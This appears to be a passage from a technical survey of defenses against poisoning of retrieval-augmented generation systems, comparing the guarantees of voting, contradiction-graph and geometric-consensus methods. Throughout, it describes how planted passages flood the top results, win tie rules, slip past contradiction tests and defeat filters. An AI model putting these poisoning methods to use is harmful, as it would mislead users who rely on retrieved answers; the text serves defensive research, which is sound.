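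The biographies show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 graded them from 0 to 100 against a reference text. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 without documents and 78.4 with ordinary RAG. Decoding aggregation scored 71.2 with η = 1 (45.6 certified, estimated from samples) and 63.4 with η = 4 (51.2 certified). Keyword counting scored 64.8 (46.6 certified). All three certified scores were lower than the model's score without documents. Llama-2-7B scored only 19.6 without documents, so its certified scores of 38.8 to 46.4 were an improvement.

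RobustRAG often reduced accuracy only slightly on short answers, but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 56% on RealtimeQA. In *ReliabilityRAG*, which shares three authors with RobustRAG, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that voting on keywords or next-token probabilities necessarily loses information. The drop in biography scores is consistent with that.

### Measured attacks and larger floods

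Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and the attacks the researchers ran did much less damage than it allows. Each attack planted one passage per question, containing either a false claim or an instruction to give the wrong answer. On the two free-text question sets, these attacks succeeded on 37–97% of questions when Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B read all the passages together, compared with 9–15% against keyword counting and 3–11% against decoding. The defended systems still answered 51–72% of the questions correctly, while their certified accuracies were 26–38%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack would be somewhere between the certified and measured figures.

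When Shen and colleagues later tested keyword counting with GPT-4o-mini, a single planted instruction among ten passages lowered its accuracy by at most three points on RealtimeQA and Natural Questions. The defense therefore still works as designed against one planted passage on a somewhat newer model.

The guarantees weaken as the number of planted passages grows. For Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was still above 50% with three planted passages out of ten. On free-text RealtimeQA, it fell to zero with five, where a majority vote cannot certify anything either.

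Certified accuracy also falls when the attacker edits one genuine passage instead of adding one. On Mistral-7B, the certified accuracy of decoding fell from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions. That of keyword counting fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions.

On Mistral-7B, keyword counting took about two to four times as long as an ordinary system, and decoding took about one to three times as long. Making ten separate calls takes less than ten times as long because each call processes only one passage.

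### When a robust answer is possible

Xiang and colleagues set the condition that useful genuine passages must outnumber planted ones. They argue that otherwise even a careful person relying only on the passages could not tell which side was right. They leave out what the person already knows because, they reason, a system with reliable memory has no reason to retrieve passages.

Many questions fail this condition even under a small attack. Zhang and colleagues found that for most queries in the original Natural Questions collection, only one of the top five retrieved passages contains the correct answer, so one planted passage is enough for a tie. RobustRAG's tests used web search, which often returns several pages on the same fact, whereas a company wiki may have only one.

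Meeting the condition does not guarantee a correct answer either. In the bridge example with four planted passages, the useful genuine passages outnumber them five to four, but decoding aggregation still returns the wrong answer, 1947.

A defense might try to break such ties by trusting higher-ranked or more recent passages. Xiang and colleagues reject this because attackers can manipulate both rank and recency. Shen and colleagues disagree about rank, arguing that top positions are hard to capture because search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Their argument is plausible for a major search engine, but a retriever that ranks by embedding similarity alone puts text that resembles the question at the top, and attackers write planted passages to resemble it.

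RobustRAG's theorems remain true under flooding because they hold only for the k′ that the researcher enters. On the bridge question with four planted passages, the lead of 2.8 falls into the fourth case and the procedure returns 0, so the wrong answer violates no guarantee. A certificate for one planted passage remains true when an attacker plants six, but it no longer applies to the system the user is querying.

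RobustRAG does not measure k′ when it runs, so it processes a flooded list of passages the same way as a clean one. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted five passages per question against a top-5 list, and an adapted version of keyword counting endorsed the planted answer on more than half of the questions their judge could score.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that RobustRAG protects only the generation phase. They call for an additional defense at retrieval against attackers who can corrupt many passages, so that fewer planted passages reach the vote. Later, *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposed two defenses that operate during retrieval. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages before the model writes an answer, with a proven limit on how far planted text can shift the meaning of the result.

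## Contradiction graphs and geometric consensus

RobustRAG loses detail because it builds its final answer from keywords or next-word probabilities rather than the passages. Other defenses use agreement among the passages only to choose which ones to trust, then generate the answer from those. Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions between the answers drawn from separate passages. *PRA-RAG* and *RAGSentinel* turn the passages into vectors and look for the region where most of them lie close together. All three keep the largest agreeing group, so they too depend on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker wrote.

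### The largest group without a contradiction

ReliabilityRAG starts, like RobustRAG, with a separate answer from each passage. For lists of up to about 20 passages, it works as follows:

1. Ask the reader to answer the question from each passage alone, and drop every passage for which it replies "I don't know".
2. Compare every pair of remaining answers with a natural language inference model, a classifier that labels one statement as following from another, contradicting it or neither.
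3. Draw a graph with one node per passage, and a line between two nodes if the classifier gives a contradiction between their answers a probability of at least 0.5.
4. Find the largest set of nodes with no line between any two of them, known as the maximum independent set.
5. If several sets tie for largest, compare the best-ranked passage in each, then the second-best, and so on, and choose the set that comes out ahead first.
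6. Give the passages in that set to the reader in full and return its answer.

Step 4 is slow for long lists because each extra passage doubles the number of possible sets. Twenty passages give about a million sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. With ten passages and Mistral-7B as the reader, the whole procedure took a median of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary system. Generating the separate answers took most of the extra time.

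The contradiction test handles differences in wording better than a count of identical answers does. In a conference presentation, Shen and colleagues described five passages about the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Three genuine passages give the answers "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14" and "iPhone", and two planted ones give "fakePhone". Counting identical answers produces a two-to-two tie between "iPhone 14" and "fakePhone". The classifier finds no contradiction between "iPhone" and "iPhone 14", so the three genuine passages form one group and outnumber the planted ones.

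Step 6 lets the reader write long answers from full passages, but any planted passage that survives the selection also reaches the reader whole.

### What the theorems assume

If the contradiction test never makes a mistake, the k − k′ genuine passages form a set without contradictions, because they agree with one another. Every planted passage contradicts every genuine one, so a contradiction-free set that contains a planted passage has no genuine ones and at most k′ members. When k′ is less than k/2, the genuine set is larger, and ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the genuine passages.

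The theorem for an imperfect test tolerates fewer planted passages. Let m = k − k′ be the number of genuine passages. Let ε₁ be the chance that the test reports a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a genuine and a planted answer. The theorem requires k′ ≤ k/5 and

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

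for some constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. The chance that the selected set contains a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

The proof covers the worst case, in which planted passages never contradict one another. It also treats errors on different pairs as independent, which is doubtful. An oddly worded genuine passage would probably cause several false contradictions at once, and an attacker who found a wording that the test misses could use it in every planted passage.

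The condition on ε₁ becomes stricter as the list grows. With 20 passages, four of them planted, m is 16 and the condition allows false contradictions on at most about 3% of genuine pairs, whatever the value of μ. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately hard one. Those scores cover all three labels, so they do not give ε₁ or ε₂ directly.

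Nor does the theorem supply a useful number for a list of that length. The proof bounds the chance that false contradictions break up the genuine group by

$$e^{-\mu(m-1)/6},$$

which is 0.54 for m = 16 and μ = ¼. Simulations are more informative. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with false contradictions on 5% of genuine pairs and missed ones on 20% or 40% of mixed pairs. The chance of a planted passage in any largest set stayed near zero up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty. The simulated errors were again independent.

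### Four against four

The graph does not distinguish genuine passages from planted ones. Planted passages that all give 1947 as the bridge's opening year do not contradict one another, so they form a contradiction-free set of size k′. The proof for a perfect contradiction test still holds if the genuine and planted passages swap roles. If planted passages make up more than half of the list, the selected set consists of exactly those passages, and the reader receives no genuine evidence. A more accurate contradiction test makes this outcome more certain.

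An attacker can also win with fewer than half. Suppose that four planted passages reach the top ten for the bridge question, one at rank 1 and the others at the bottom:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year given | 1947 | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | 1931 | 1932 | 1932 | 1947 | 1947 | 1947 |

With a perfect test, the five passages that give 1932 form the largest set, and the planted group has only four members. Suppose the test wrongly reports a contradiction between the answers from ranks 6 and 7, perhaps because one gives the date of the opening ceremony and the other the date of the first traffic. The two passages can then no longer belong to the same set, so the largest genuine sets are {2, 3, 4, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 7}. Each has four members, which ties it with the planted set {1, 8, 9, 10}.

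The tie rule compares the best-ranked members first. The planted set contains the rank 1 passage, so it wins, although its other three passages are at the bottom of the list. The reader receives four passages that all give 1947. A majority vote over the years in the same ten passages would have returned 1932 by five to four.

A single false contradiction among the five genuine passages is enough for this. The passages form ten pairs, so if errors are independent and occur at the 5% rate from the simulations, there is at least one false contradiction 40% of the time.

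The tie rule relies on top ranks being hard for an attacker to reach, but Shen and colleagues tested it on Google result snippets that they had reordered with a separate model instead of using Google's own ranking. The model scores how well a text matches the question, and its order reflects little of the information about site reputation that a search engine uses, so planted passages could rank well under it.

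### Passages that give no answer

The published pseudocode does not remove non-answers such as "I don't know", but in their experiments Shen and colleagues removed the passages that produced them before building the graph. If non-answers stayed in, they would contradict nothing, so their passages could join every group. Every group would grow by the same amount, so the comparison between groups would not change, but useless passages would reach the final prompt.

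As a result, k in the theorems means the number of passages that yield an answer, which is often much smaller than the number retrieved. In the search results that Shen and colleagues collected, the correct answer appeared word for word in 26% of passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages in ten. Some others may give the answer in different words, but an attacker could often match the genuine group with about three planted passages instead of five. One planted passage alongside three genuine ones that answer the question already exceeds the one-fifth limit, because it makes up a quarter of the graph.

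### Sampling passages by rank

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws random samples instead of checking every set. In the experiments with 50 passages, it drew 20 pairs of passages and had the reader answer from each pair. The chance of drawing the passage at rank i was proportional to 0.9^(i−1). It then built the contradiction graph from the 20 answers, with each pair as one node.

The guarantee for this version depends on the planted passages' share of the total weight, written η, instead of their number. A random pair contains no planted passage with probability (1 − η)². With a perfect contradiction test, more than half of the pairs have to be clean, which requires η to be below about 0.29. The chance that too few of T pairs are clean is then at most

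$$e^{-2T\left((1-\eta)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}.$$

For η = 0.1 and T = 20, this is about 2%.

With these weights, rank 1 carries about 10% of the total, and the top four ranks carry 35%. Four planted passages at the top break the condition, while 38 planted passages at ranks 13 to 50 carry 28% and satisfy it. The condition can also hold by too small a margin to give a useful bound. With planted passages at ranks 1 and 2, for example, the bound on failure after 20 draws is 38%. These shares are for the full list, and removing non-answers would increase the share of the passages that remain.

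### Results by attack position

Shen and colleagues replaced the passage at a chosen rank with a planted one, so their experiments measure the effect of a planted passage at that rank, not how hard it is to reach that rank. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained an instruction to give a wrong answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 100.

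| Task and system | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defense | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA, keyword counting | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, no defense | 67 | 31 | 41 |
| Natural Questions, keyword counting | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies, no defense | 81 | 66 | 10 |
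| Biographies, keyword counting | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG was almost as accurate as an undefended system when there was no attack, and its gain over keyword counting was largest for biographies. Its accuracy on the two question sets fell by about six points when the planted passage was at rank 1 and by at most one point when it was at rank 10. Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA was an exception, scoring 68% with the planted passage at rank 1 and 60% at rank 10. Shen and colleagues suspect that this model gives more weight to text near the end of its input.

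The sampling version depends more on the planted passage's rank. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B and 50 passages, the attack success rate was roughly 22% with that passage at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50. Keyword counting had a lower rate at rank 1.

Some of the protection comes from steps other than the contradiction test. In another experiment with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, Shen and colleagues reversed each test result with a probability of one half, so the graph carried no information. Accuracy under attack was 51–55%, while the undefended system scored 49% with the planted passage at rank 1 and 12% at rank 10. Dropping non-answers and giving the reader fewer passages probably explain the difference.

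The setup of the tests with several planted passages favoured the defense. Shen and colleagues replaced every genuine passage that lacked the correct answer with a rewording of one that contained it, so every genuine passage supported the correct answer. They also put the planted passages at the lowest ranks, so a planted passage could never win a tie by holding rank 1. With four planted passages out of ten, Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with the defense, against 26% with keyword counting.

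They also tried an attack aimed at the contradiction test. The planted passage instructed the reader to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B the false one. The classifier rarely treats "1932 or 1947" as contradicting "1932", so the passage can join the genuine group. When placed at rank 1 of 50, the planted passage entered the selected set on 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the plain attack. Accuracy did not fall, because a reader that receives "1932 or 1947" next to "1932" usually answers 1932. The experiment used only one planted passage.

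An attacker could also write a passage that yields the correct answer when the reader receives it alone and a false one when other passages accompany it. Shen and colleagues consider this impractical because a harmful passage has to diverge from the genuine ones, and the classifier could detect that divergence. But the classifier compares only the answers from separate calls, and in this attack those answers agree. RobustRAG avoids this weakness because it never puts two isolated groups of passages into one prompt.

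### A tight majority of subsets

*PRA-RAG* selects passages by comparing their embeddings, without separate calls to the reader. It retrieves eight passages by default, forms all 56 groups of three, and joins the embeddings of each group's passages into one long vector. For each group, it finds the smallest angle around that group's vector that contains more than half of the 56 vectors, and it chooses the group with the smallest such angle. It then averages the embeddings of the three chosen passages, weighted by their similarity to the question, and gives this average to the reader in place of text. If the reader accepts only text, Llama3-8B first turns the average into words.

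The majority in this method is a majority of groups. A group is clean if none of its n passages is planted, and the guarantee requires

$$\binom{K-k'}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n},$$

where K is the number of retrieved passages. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups of three are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the condition fails. For long lists, the tolerated share of planted passages approaches 21% with groups of three and 13% with groups of five. Larger groups therefore reduce the number of planted passages the guarantee allows, although the paper associates them with greater security because its bound on the shift in meaning becomes smaller.

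That bound limits the angle between the results with and without an attack. It averaged 1.23 radians (70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B in the default experiments on Natural Questions. Vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit of 100 degrees excludes very little. Unlike RobustRAG's certificates, a bound on the angle does not certify the answer.

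The paper also reports the bound for up to three planted passages among twelve. With three planted passages and groups of three, only 84 of the 220 groups are clean, which violates the condition. The procedure as printed would have to read position 246 in a sorted list of 220 distances, so it cannot have produced the reported value.

The bound holds wherever planted passages lie in the embedding space, but concluding that the chosen group is clean requires assuming that every group with a planted passage lies farther from the centre than most clean groups by some margin. The paper acknowledges that no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice if the margin is zero.

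*PRA-RAG* reports in its introduction 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned. The experiments retrieve eight passages and round the number poisoned down from 1.6 to one, so the actual share was 12.5%. The detailed results for the PoisonedRAG attack with Vicuna-7B show 68% accuracy and 1% attack success, compared with 35% and 33% without a defense.

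The low attack success rates sometimes came with low accuracy. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the system gave the planted answer 3% of the time and the correct one 37% of the time, so most answers were neither. Keyword counting gave the planted answer 24% of the time and the correct one 56% of the time. With the newer GPT-5-mini, attack success and accuracy were 4% and 55% on Natural Questions, 0% and 59% on MS MARCO, and 9% and 43% on HotpotQA.

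In one experiment the poisoned share actually was 20%, with four planted passages among 20. Fewer than half of the groups were clean, so the counting condition no longer held, but attack success with Mistral-7B stayed at 3% or less. The defense probably worked because the planted passages' embeddings lay apart from the others. The paper reports no attack success rates for higher shares.

### The geometric median

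*RAGSentinel* also looks for a majority among vectors, but its vectors reflect how each passage affects a model. A separate open model, by default the BGE-M3 encoder, processes the question alone and then with each passage. A passage's shift is the difference between the model's internal states with and without that passage. The method keeps the dimensions that respond most strongly, shortens unusually long shifts and subtracts the average shift to remove what the passages share because they are about the same topic. The resulting vectors, z₁ to z_k, should show where the passages differ.

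Their centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert.$$

The system scores each passage by combining its angular distance from c with its average distance from its nearest neighbours (four when k is 10). It removes passages whose score exceeds a limit computed from the scores. It passes at most half of the original list, closest first, to the reader in a single call.

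The theorem guarantees that the reader receives only genuine passages, and exactly half of the list (rounded up), under three assumptions. Fewer than half of the passages are planted, the genuine vectors lie close together, and every planted vector is at least a certain angular distance from every genuine one. These distances also have to satisfy several inequalities. One of them comes from the error of the geometric median, which can be as far from the genuine group's centre as

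$$\eta_c = \frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta_E,$$

where Δ_E is the largest distance between two genuine vectors. The genuine centre's distance from the origin has to be larger than this error.

The method subtracts the average, so the vectors sum to zero. The planted group's centre therefore lies on the opposite side of the origin from the genuine centre, and is (k − k′)/k′ times as far out. The table uses this ratio to show how far out the planted group must be for the theorem to apply to ten passages. It also gives the results that *RAGSentinel* reports for the PoisonedRAG attack, averaged over three question sets.

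| Planted passages among ten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error of the median, in units of Δ_E | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Required distance of the planted centre, in units of Δ_E | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Average attack success rate | 6% | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| Average accuracy | 68% | 61% | 53% | 44% |

The planted group would have to be at least about six times as far from the origin as the two most distant genuine passages are from each other. Real search results are seldom uniform enough for that. All four columns satisfy the honest-majority assumption, yet with four planted passages the attack succeeded on more than a third of the questions, so the separation conditions must often have failed. With five planted passages, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.

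Unlike ReliabilityRAG, this method does not remove non-answers first, so they affect where the majority lies. The paper's own examples show the problem. For a question about which network broadcast an episode of a television series, the passage closest to the consensus describes an educational video about teenage relationships, and the one that says where the episode aired comes third. The system still removed both planted passages and answered correctly. In another example, about withdrawals from a retirement account, two genuine pages that did not contain the answer were farther from the consensus than one of the planted passages.

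In the main experiments, where one passage out of ten was planted, attack success against the filter was at most 11% across three models, three question sets and three attacks, compared with up to 40% against keyword counting. Without an attack, however, the filter lowered accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO.

The paper also tests three adaptive attacks. For each question, the attacker generates 50 candidate passages, simulates the defense and keeps the candidate most likely to evade one part of it. The first attack chooses the passage closest to the geometric median, the second keeps the shift just small enough that the defense does not shorten it, and the third hides the shift in dimensions that the defense discards. These attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time, little more often than the ordinary attack. The threat model assumes the attacker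 does not know the defender's encoder, but the simulation used BGE-M3, the defender's default, so this was a fairly strong test. Each attack planted only one passage per question, so none used several coordinated passages to move the median.

### Past half

The paper reports no results for more than five planted passages out of ten, so what happens beyond that is an inference from the method. Suppose that six planted passages reach the top ten for the bridge question and four genuine ones remain. Ignore the mistaken 1931, and put the genuine passages at position 0 on a line and the planted ones at position 1. A point at position x between them has a total distance of

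$$4x + 6(1 - x) = 6 - 2x,$$

which is smallest at x = 1. The median therefore sits on the planted group, and the genuine passages become the outliers.

The neighbour distances give the same result. Each planted passage has five others at the same point, so its four nearest neighbours are all planted and its average distance is zero. A genuine passage has only three genuine neighbours, so at least one of its four nearest must be planted. The filter would pass five planted passages to the reader and remove all the genuine ones, whereas an undefended reader would have received four passages with other dates. Real vectors do not lie on a line, but the outcome should be the same when the planted passages are similar enough to one another.

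*RAGSentinel* states its honest-majority limit openly and leaves higher shares to future work.

### Three models reading the same passages

A system can also look for consensus among models. The last layer of *TriShieldRAG* is a vote among language models from three vendors, on the theory that a passage that misleads one may not mislead the others. All three read the same retrieved passages together. As planted text came to fill the whole context, agreement among the models rose to 0.96 and the attack success rate approached 99%.

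The models' agreement did not indicate a correct answer here, because they had all read the same false evidence. Three models that read the same ten passages about the bridge have no more information about its opening than one model does. The paper concludes that "Isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence". But isolation does not make passages by one author independent, so six planted passages would still yield six answers of 1947.

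The paper predicted that its defense would hold until planted passages made up half of the retrieved set. The measured thresholds on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. On Natural Questions, an attacker who knew the defense also defeated its first layer, a filter on incoming documents. Every tested document passed the filter when the attacker left out the copied question at its start and added a plausible title. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% against a system with no defense.

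### The assumed bounds

The limits below are not directly comparable because the defenses count different things: answers, passages that yield an answer, all retrieved passages, groups of passages or total weight. The last column describes what can happen beyond each limit. Its entries for ReliabilityRAG with a perfect test and for the geometric median are inferences from the methods.

| Defense | Assumed bound on planted passages (k′) | Other assumptions | Past the bound |
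|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, majority vote | Smaller than the correct answer's lead among the remaining genuine passages | The attacker cannot edit genuine passages | The planted answer can tie or win |
| RobustRAG, keyword counting | Too few to lift an invented keyword over the threshold; one in ten at the default settings | As for majority voting | The planted answer reaches the final prompt beside the correct one |
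| RobustRAG, decoding | Smaller than the lead in summed probability, less the threshold η | As for majority voting | The attacker may insert words |
| ReliabilityRAG, imperfect test | At most k/5, counting only passages that yield an answer | Low, independent error rates and a long list | No guarantee, though simulations show little failure up to about a third |
| ReliabilityRAG, perfect test | Fewer than k/2, counted the same way | Genuine passages agree, and every planted one contradicts them | The system selects only planted passages |
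| ReliabilityRAG, sampling pairs | Less than about 29% of the total weight | A perfect contradiction test and enough samples | Most samples may contain planted text |
| *PRA-RAG* | Few enough that over half of all groups are clean; one in eight by default | Groups with planted passages lie apart from clean ones | The bound on the shift in meaning no longer applies |
| *RAGSentinel* | Fewer than k/2, counting all retrieved passages | Genuine vectors lie close together and far from planted ones | The median settles on the planted group, and the filter removes genuine passages |
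| *TriShieldRAG* | Half predicted, 21–56% measured | Source labels identify untrusted documents | The models agree on the planted answer |

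## How a few planted passages fill the top-k

All of these limits apply to the number of planted passages among those retrieved, regardless of what share of the collection the attacker wrote.

### Share of the collection and share of the top-k

Li and colleagues count the planted passages that the retriever returns for a question and call this number the occupancy. If P is the set of planted passages and K the genuine collection, the occupancy and its share of the list are

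$$m_k(q) = |R_k(q, K \cup P) \cap P|, \qquad \rho_k(q) = \frac{m_k(q)}{k}.$$

Researchers assume the value of k′ in a certificate, while m_k is the number of planted passages the retriever actually returns. A question is exposed if m_k is at least 1, and when k = 5, planted passages are a majority of the top-k if m_k is at least 3.

The Natural Questions collection holds 2,681,468 passages. Three planted passages are only about one in 900,000, but if the retriever returns all three in its top 5, ρ is 60%. The size of the collection hardly matters because almost none of its passages score high enough to be near the top 5. For m planted passages to enter the top k, the m-th best of them has to outscore only the (k − m + 1)-th best genuine passage. To fill three of five places, for example, the third-best planted passage has to outscore the third-best genuine one.

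Suppose the attacker plants three passages about the bridge, and the retriever gives these invented similarity scores:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Year given | 1947 | 1947 | 1932 | 1932 | 1947 | 1932 | 1931 |

With k = 5, the vote goes to 1947 by three to two. The weakest planted passage scores below two genuine ones but still makes the top five because it scores above the third. Adding a million passages on other subjects would not change the list. The attacker also has a scoring advantage because the planted passages answer this exact question, while a genuine article about a bridge covers many things.

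### Occupancy on Natural Questions

Li and colleagues measured occupancy on 1,000 Natural Questions queries with four retrieval seeds, 4,000 cases in total. For each question, the open model Qwen2.5-7B made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote three passages supporting it in different words. BM25, a formula that ranks passages by shared keywords, selected 50 genuine passages. The researchers added the three planted passages, ranked all 53 with Contriever, an embedding model, and gave the top five to the reader, also Qwen2.5-7B.

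At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of the targeted questions. All three did for 52.9%, making up a majority of the retrieved passages.

The voting defenses did little to stop the attack. Among exposed cases, it succeeded 57.6% of the time against an undefended system and 51.2% against RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Without an attack, those two defenses also lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, so on this test they prevented more correct answers than wrong ones.

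The table breaks the results down by occupancy. The shares for one and two planted passages are estimates based on the overall success rate of 51.2%. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers changed only the number of planted passages, keeping the question and the genuine evidence fixed.

| Planted passages in the top five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 6% | about 15% | about 26% | 53% |
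| Attack success against the voting defenses | – | 22.8% | 51.9% | 59.1% |
| Attack success with no defense, evidence fixed | 6.4% | 48.4% | 54.3% | 57.8% |

The two rows of success rates come from different samples, so only large differences between them are meaningful. One planted passage misled the undefended reader about half the time, and voting roughly halved that rate. Voting had no advantage with three planted passages and almost none with two, even though three of the five passages were still genuine in the latter case.

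The row for the voting defenses also mixes the effect of planted passages with that of question difficulty. Planted passages probably take more places in the top-k on questions that the collection covers poorly, and those questions are harder even without an attack. The experiment with fixed evidence removes this problem for the undefended reader.

Two planted passages can beat three genuine ones because, as Xiang and colleagues noted, a genuine passage that does not answer the question does not help. Without an attack, the undefended system answered only a third of the questions correctly, so many retrieved lists probably contained at most one useful genuine passage. Li and colleagues make the same point and stress that their results do not contradict the certificates, whose conditions depend on how many genuine passages give a useful, consistent answer.

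The experiment uses simple versions of both defenses. Its RobustRAG takes a plurality vote over short answers, and its ReliabilityRAG picks the largest group of passages with the same answer. Because two answers either match or do not, these rules are equivalent, and the two systems gave identical output on every question. The experiment therefore does not test keyword counting, decoding aggregation or ReliabilityRAG's graded contradiction scores.

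The pattern also held on HotpotQA, where the attack succeeded slightly more often with the vote (75.1%) than without it (73.5%). It held with the newer reader Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions too, where the attack succeeded on 47.7% of exposed cases with the vote and 52.8% without it. Both readers are small, and nobody has published the same measurement for a frontier model.

### Planted passages that have to pass the first search

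Planted passages added directly to the pool of 50 skip the keyword search that selects the pool. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they indexed the passages in the full collection, so the passages reached the pool only if BM25 retrieved them. This is closer to what a real attacker faces.

| | Added to the pool | Indexed in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
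| All three in the top five | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| Attack success in exposed cases, no defense | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Attack success in exposed cases, voting | 51.2% | 41.7% |

The keyword search more than halved how often planted passages made up a majority of the retrieved results, but the attack's success rate on exposed questions fell much less. If unexposed questions never produce the planted answer, the attack succeeded on about 39% of all targeted questions without a defense and 32% with voting.

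An attacker doesn't need a majority of the retrieved passages. All three planted passages reached the top five in about 26% of exposed cases (19.9 out of 76.6). Even if the vote lost every one of those, at least 16 of its 41.7 percentage points came from questions where planted passages were a minority of the top five.

The planted passages in this test were ordinary encyclopedia-style text. An attacker who knows that a keyword search comes first could probably recover some of the lost places by copying the question into each passage, as PoisonedRAG does.

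### Genuine passages that compete for places

Genuine passages on the same question also leave fewer top-k slots for planted ones, as in the expanded collections of Zhang and colleagues. Their benchmark covers 13 poisoning attacks and seven defenses, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Contriever as the retriever and k = 5. They made a medium and a large expanded version of each of five question sets. For every targeted question, GPT-4o-mini wrote extra passages supporting the correct answer, 5 for the medium version and 30 for the large one.

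The F1 scores in the benchmark can be read as occupancy. If the attacker plants M passages and m of them reach the list, precision is m/k and recall is m/M, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{k + M}.$$

Several attacks reach an F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible only if M equals k. Each question therefore has five planted passages, and F1 equals ρ. The table converts the Natural Questions results for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK into planted passages per top-5 list. CorruptRAG-AK builds each planted passage around both the correct answer and the false one so that a single passage can work on its own.

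| Genuine passages added per question | 0 | 5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG: planted passages in the top five | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| PoisonedRAG: attack success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK: planted passages in the top five | 4.75 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| CorruptRAG-AK: attack success | 88% | 50% | 20% |

These occupancies are close to what a random draw would give. If five planted and five added passages matched the question equally well, a top-5 list would contain 2.5 planted ones on average, and the measured figure for PoisonedRAG is 2.4. With 30 added passages, a random draw would give 0.7, and the measured figure is 0.95. So the attacker's share of the list depends on how many planted passages there are relative to genuine ones that match the question about as well.

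The expansions favor the defender because Zhang and colleagues put the question itself at the start of every added passage, as PoisonedRAG does to rank highly. Genuine web pages and company documents rarely begin with the user's exact words, so the same number of them would take fewer places in the top-k.

The attack's success also depends on whether the planted passages in the list convince the reader. When GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote PoisonedRAG's false passages, the success rate on the original collection rose from 62% to 84%, even though occupancy was slightly lower (4.65 instead of 4.8).

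This probably helps to explain why another result looks better for voting than Li and colleagues' result. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of seven attacks that plant a chosen wrong answer from 51–97% to 23–31%, although planted passages filled an average of 3.9 to 4.8 of the five places. Accuracy under attack was 39–46%, compared with 82% for the ordinary system without an attack. This version of RobustRAG ranks keywords and then asks the model for a final answer, a step that a plurality vote lacks, so GPT-4o-mini could still draw on its memory. Some planted passages may also have failed to produce the false answer in isolation.

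Planted passages can also make the system refuse to answer. One attack in the benchmark, which plants text instructing the reader to refuse, succeeded on 85% of questions without a defense and on 53% against RobustRAG. Dropping "I don't know" replies protects the count only if a remaining genuine passage answers the question.

How many planted passages reach the top-k also depends on how the retriever measures similarity. Some systems compare embeddings by angle alone. Others use the dot product, which also grows with the length of the vectors and so gives an attacker another way to raise a passage's score. Phantom, an attack that targets every question containing a trigger phrase, got none of its passages into the top five on Natural Questions under the angle measure but almost filled the list under the dot product (F1 of 0.95). PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62% when the user's question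 was reworded before the search, a change that might have broken the match with the planted text.

### Longer lists

Retrieving more passages lowers ρ if the number of planted passages stays the same. Li and colleagues kept it at three and varied k:

| Passages retrieved (k) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible ρ | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Attack success in exposed cases, no defense | 53.1% | 54.3% | 52.4% | 51.7% |

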